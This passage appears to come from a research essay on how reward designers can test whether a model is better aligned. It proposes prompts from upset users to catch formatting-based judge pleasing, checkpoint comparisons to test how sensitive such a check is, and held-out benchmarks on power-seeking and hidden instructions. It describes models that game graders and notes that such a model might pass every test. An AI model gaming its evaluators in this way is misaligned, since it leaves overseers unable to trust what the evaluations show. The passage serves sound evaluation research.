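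When a paper does claim that its reward produces a better-aligned model, the designers are well placed to run a first test. Lai and colleagues already had two language models trained with different judges, and they knew of a specific rival goal, pleasing the judge with formatting. They could write 200 messages from upset users for whom a bulleted list would be out of place, then compare how often each model uses one anyway. They would also have to check that both models can write a warm reply without a list when a user asks for one. Writing the messages would take about ten hours, at three minutes each.

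The same experiment could show whether the test is too weak. One of the two training runs went badly, so the researchers could apply the test to a checkpoint from shortly before that model's benchmark scores fell. If the checkpoint already used far more lists than the other model, the test would have detected a problem that the benchmarks had not. If both used a similar number of lists, either the model had learned some other bad habit or the test was not sensitive enough, and a later model's pass would be weak evidence. Designers without a failed run could train a small copy on a deliberately bad reward, such as one based only on formatting.

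Research on fixing known alignment failures already includes more demanding tests. In their study of automated researchers, Chen and colleagues required the held-out benchmark for each problem to involve the same underlying cause but differ in scenario, subject or format. For power-seeking, they held out some of one benchmark's text-based games, and for resistance to hidden instructions, they used tasks in which the model acts as an agent. They then ran Petri audits in scenarios that the auditor invented. A model that had learned to please graders might still pass all of these tests.
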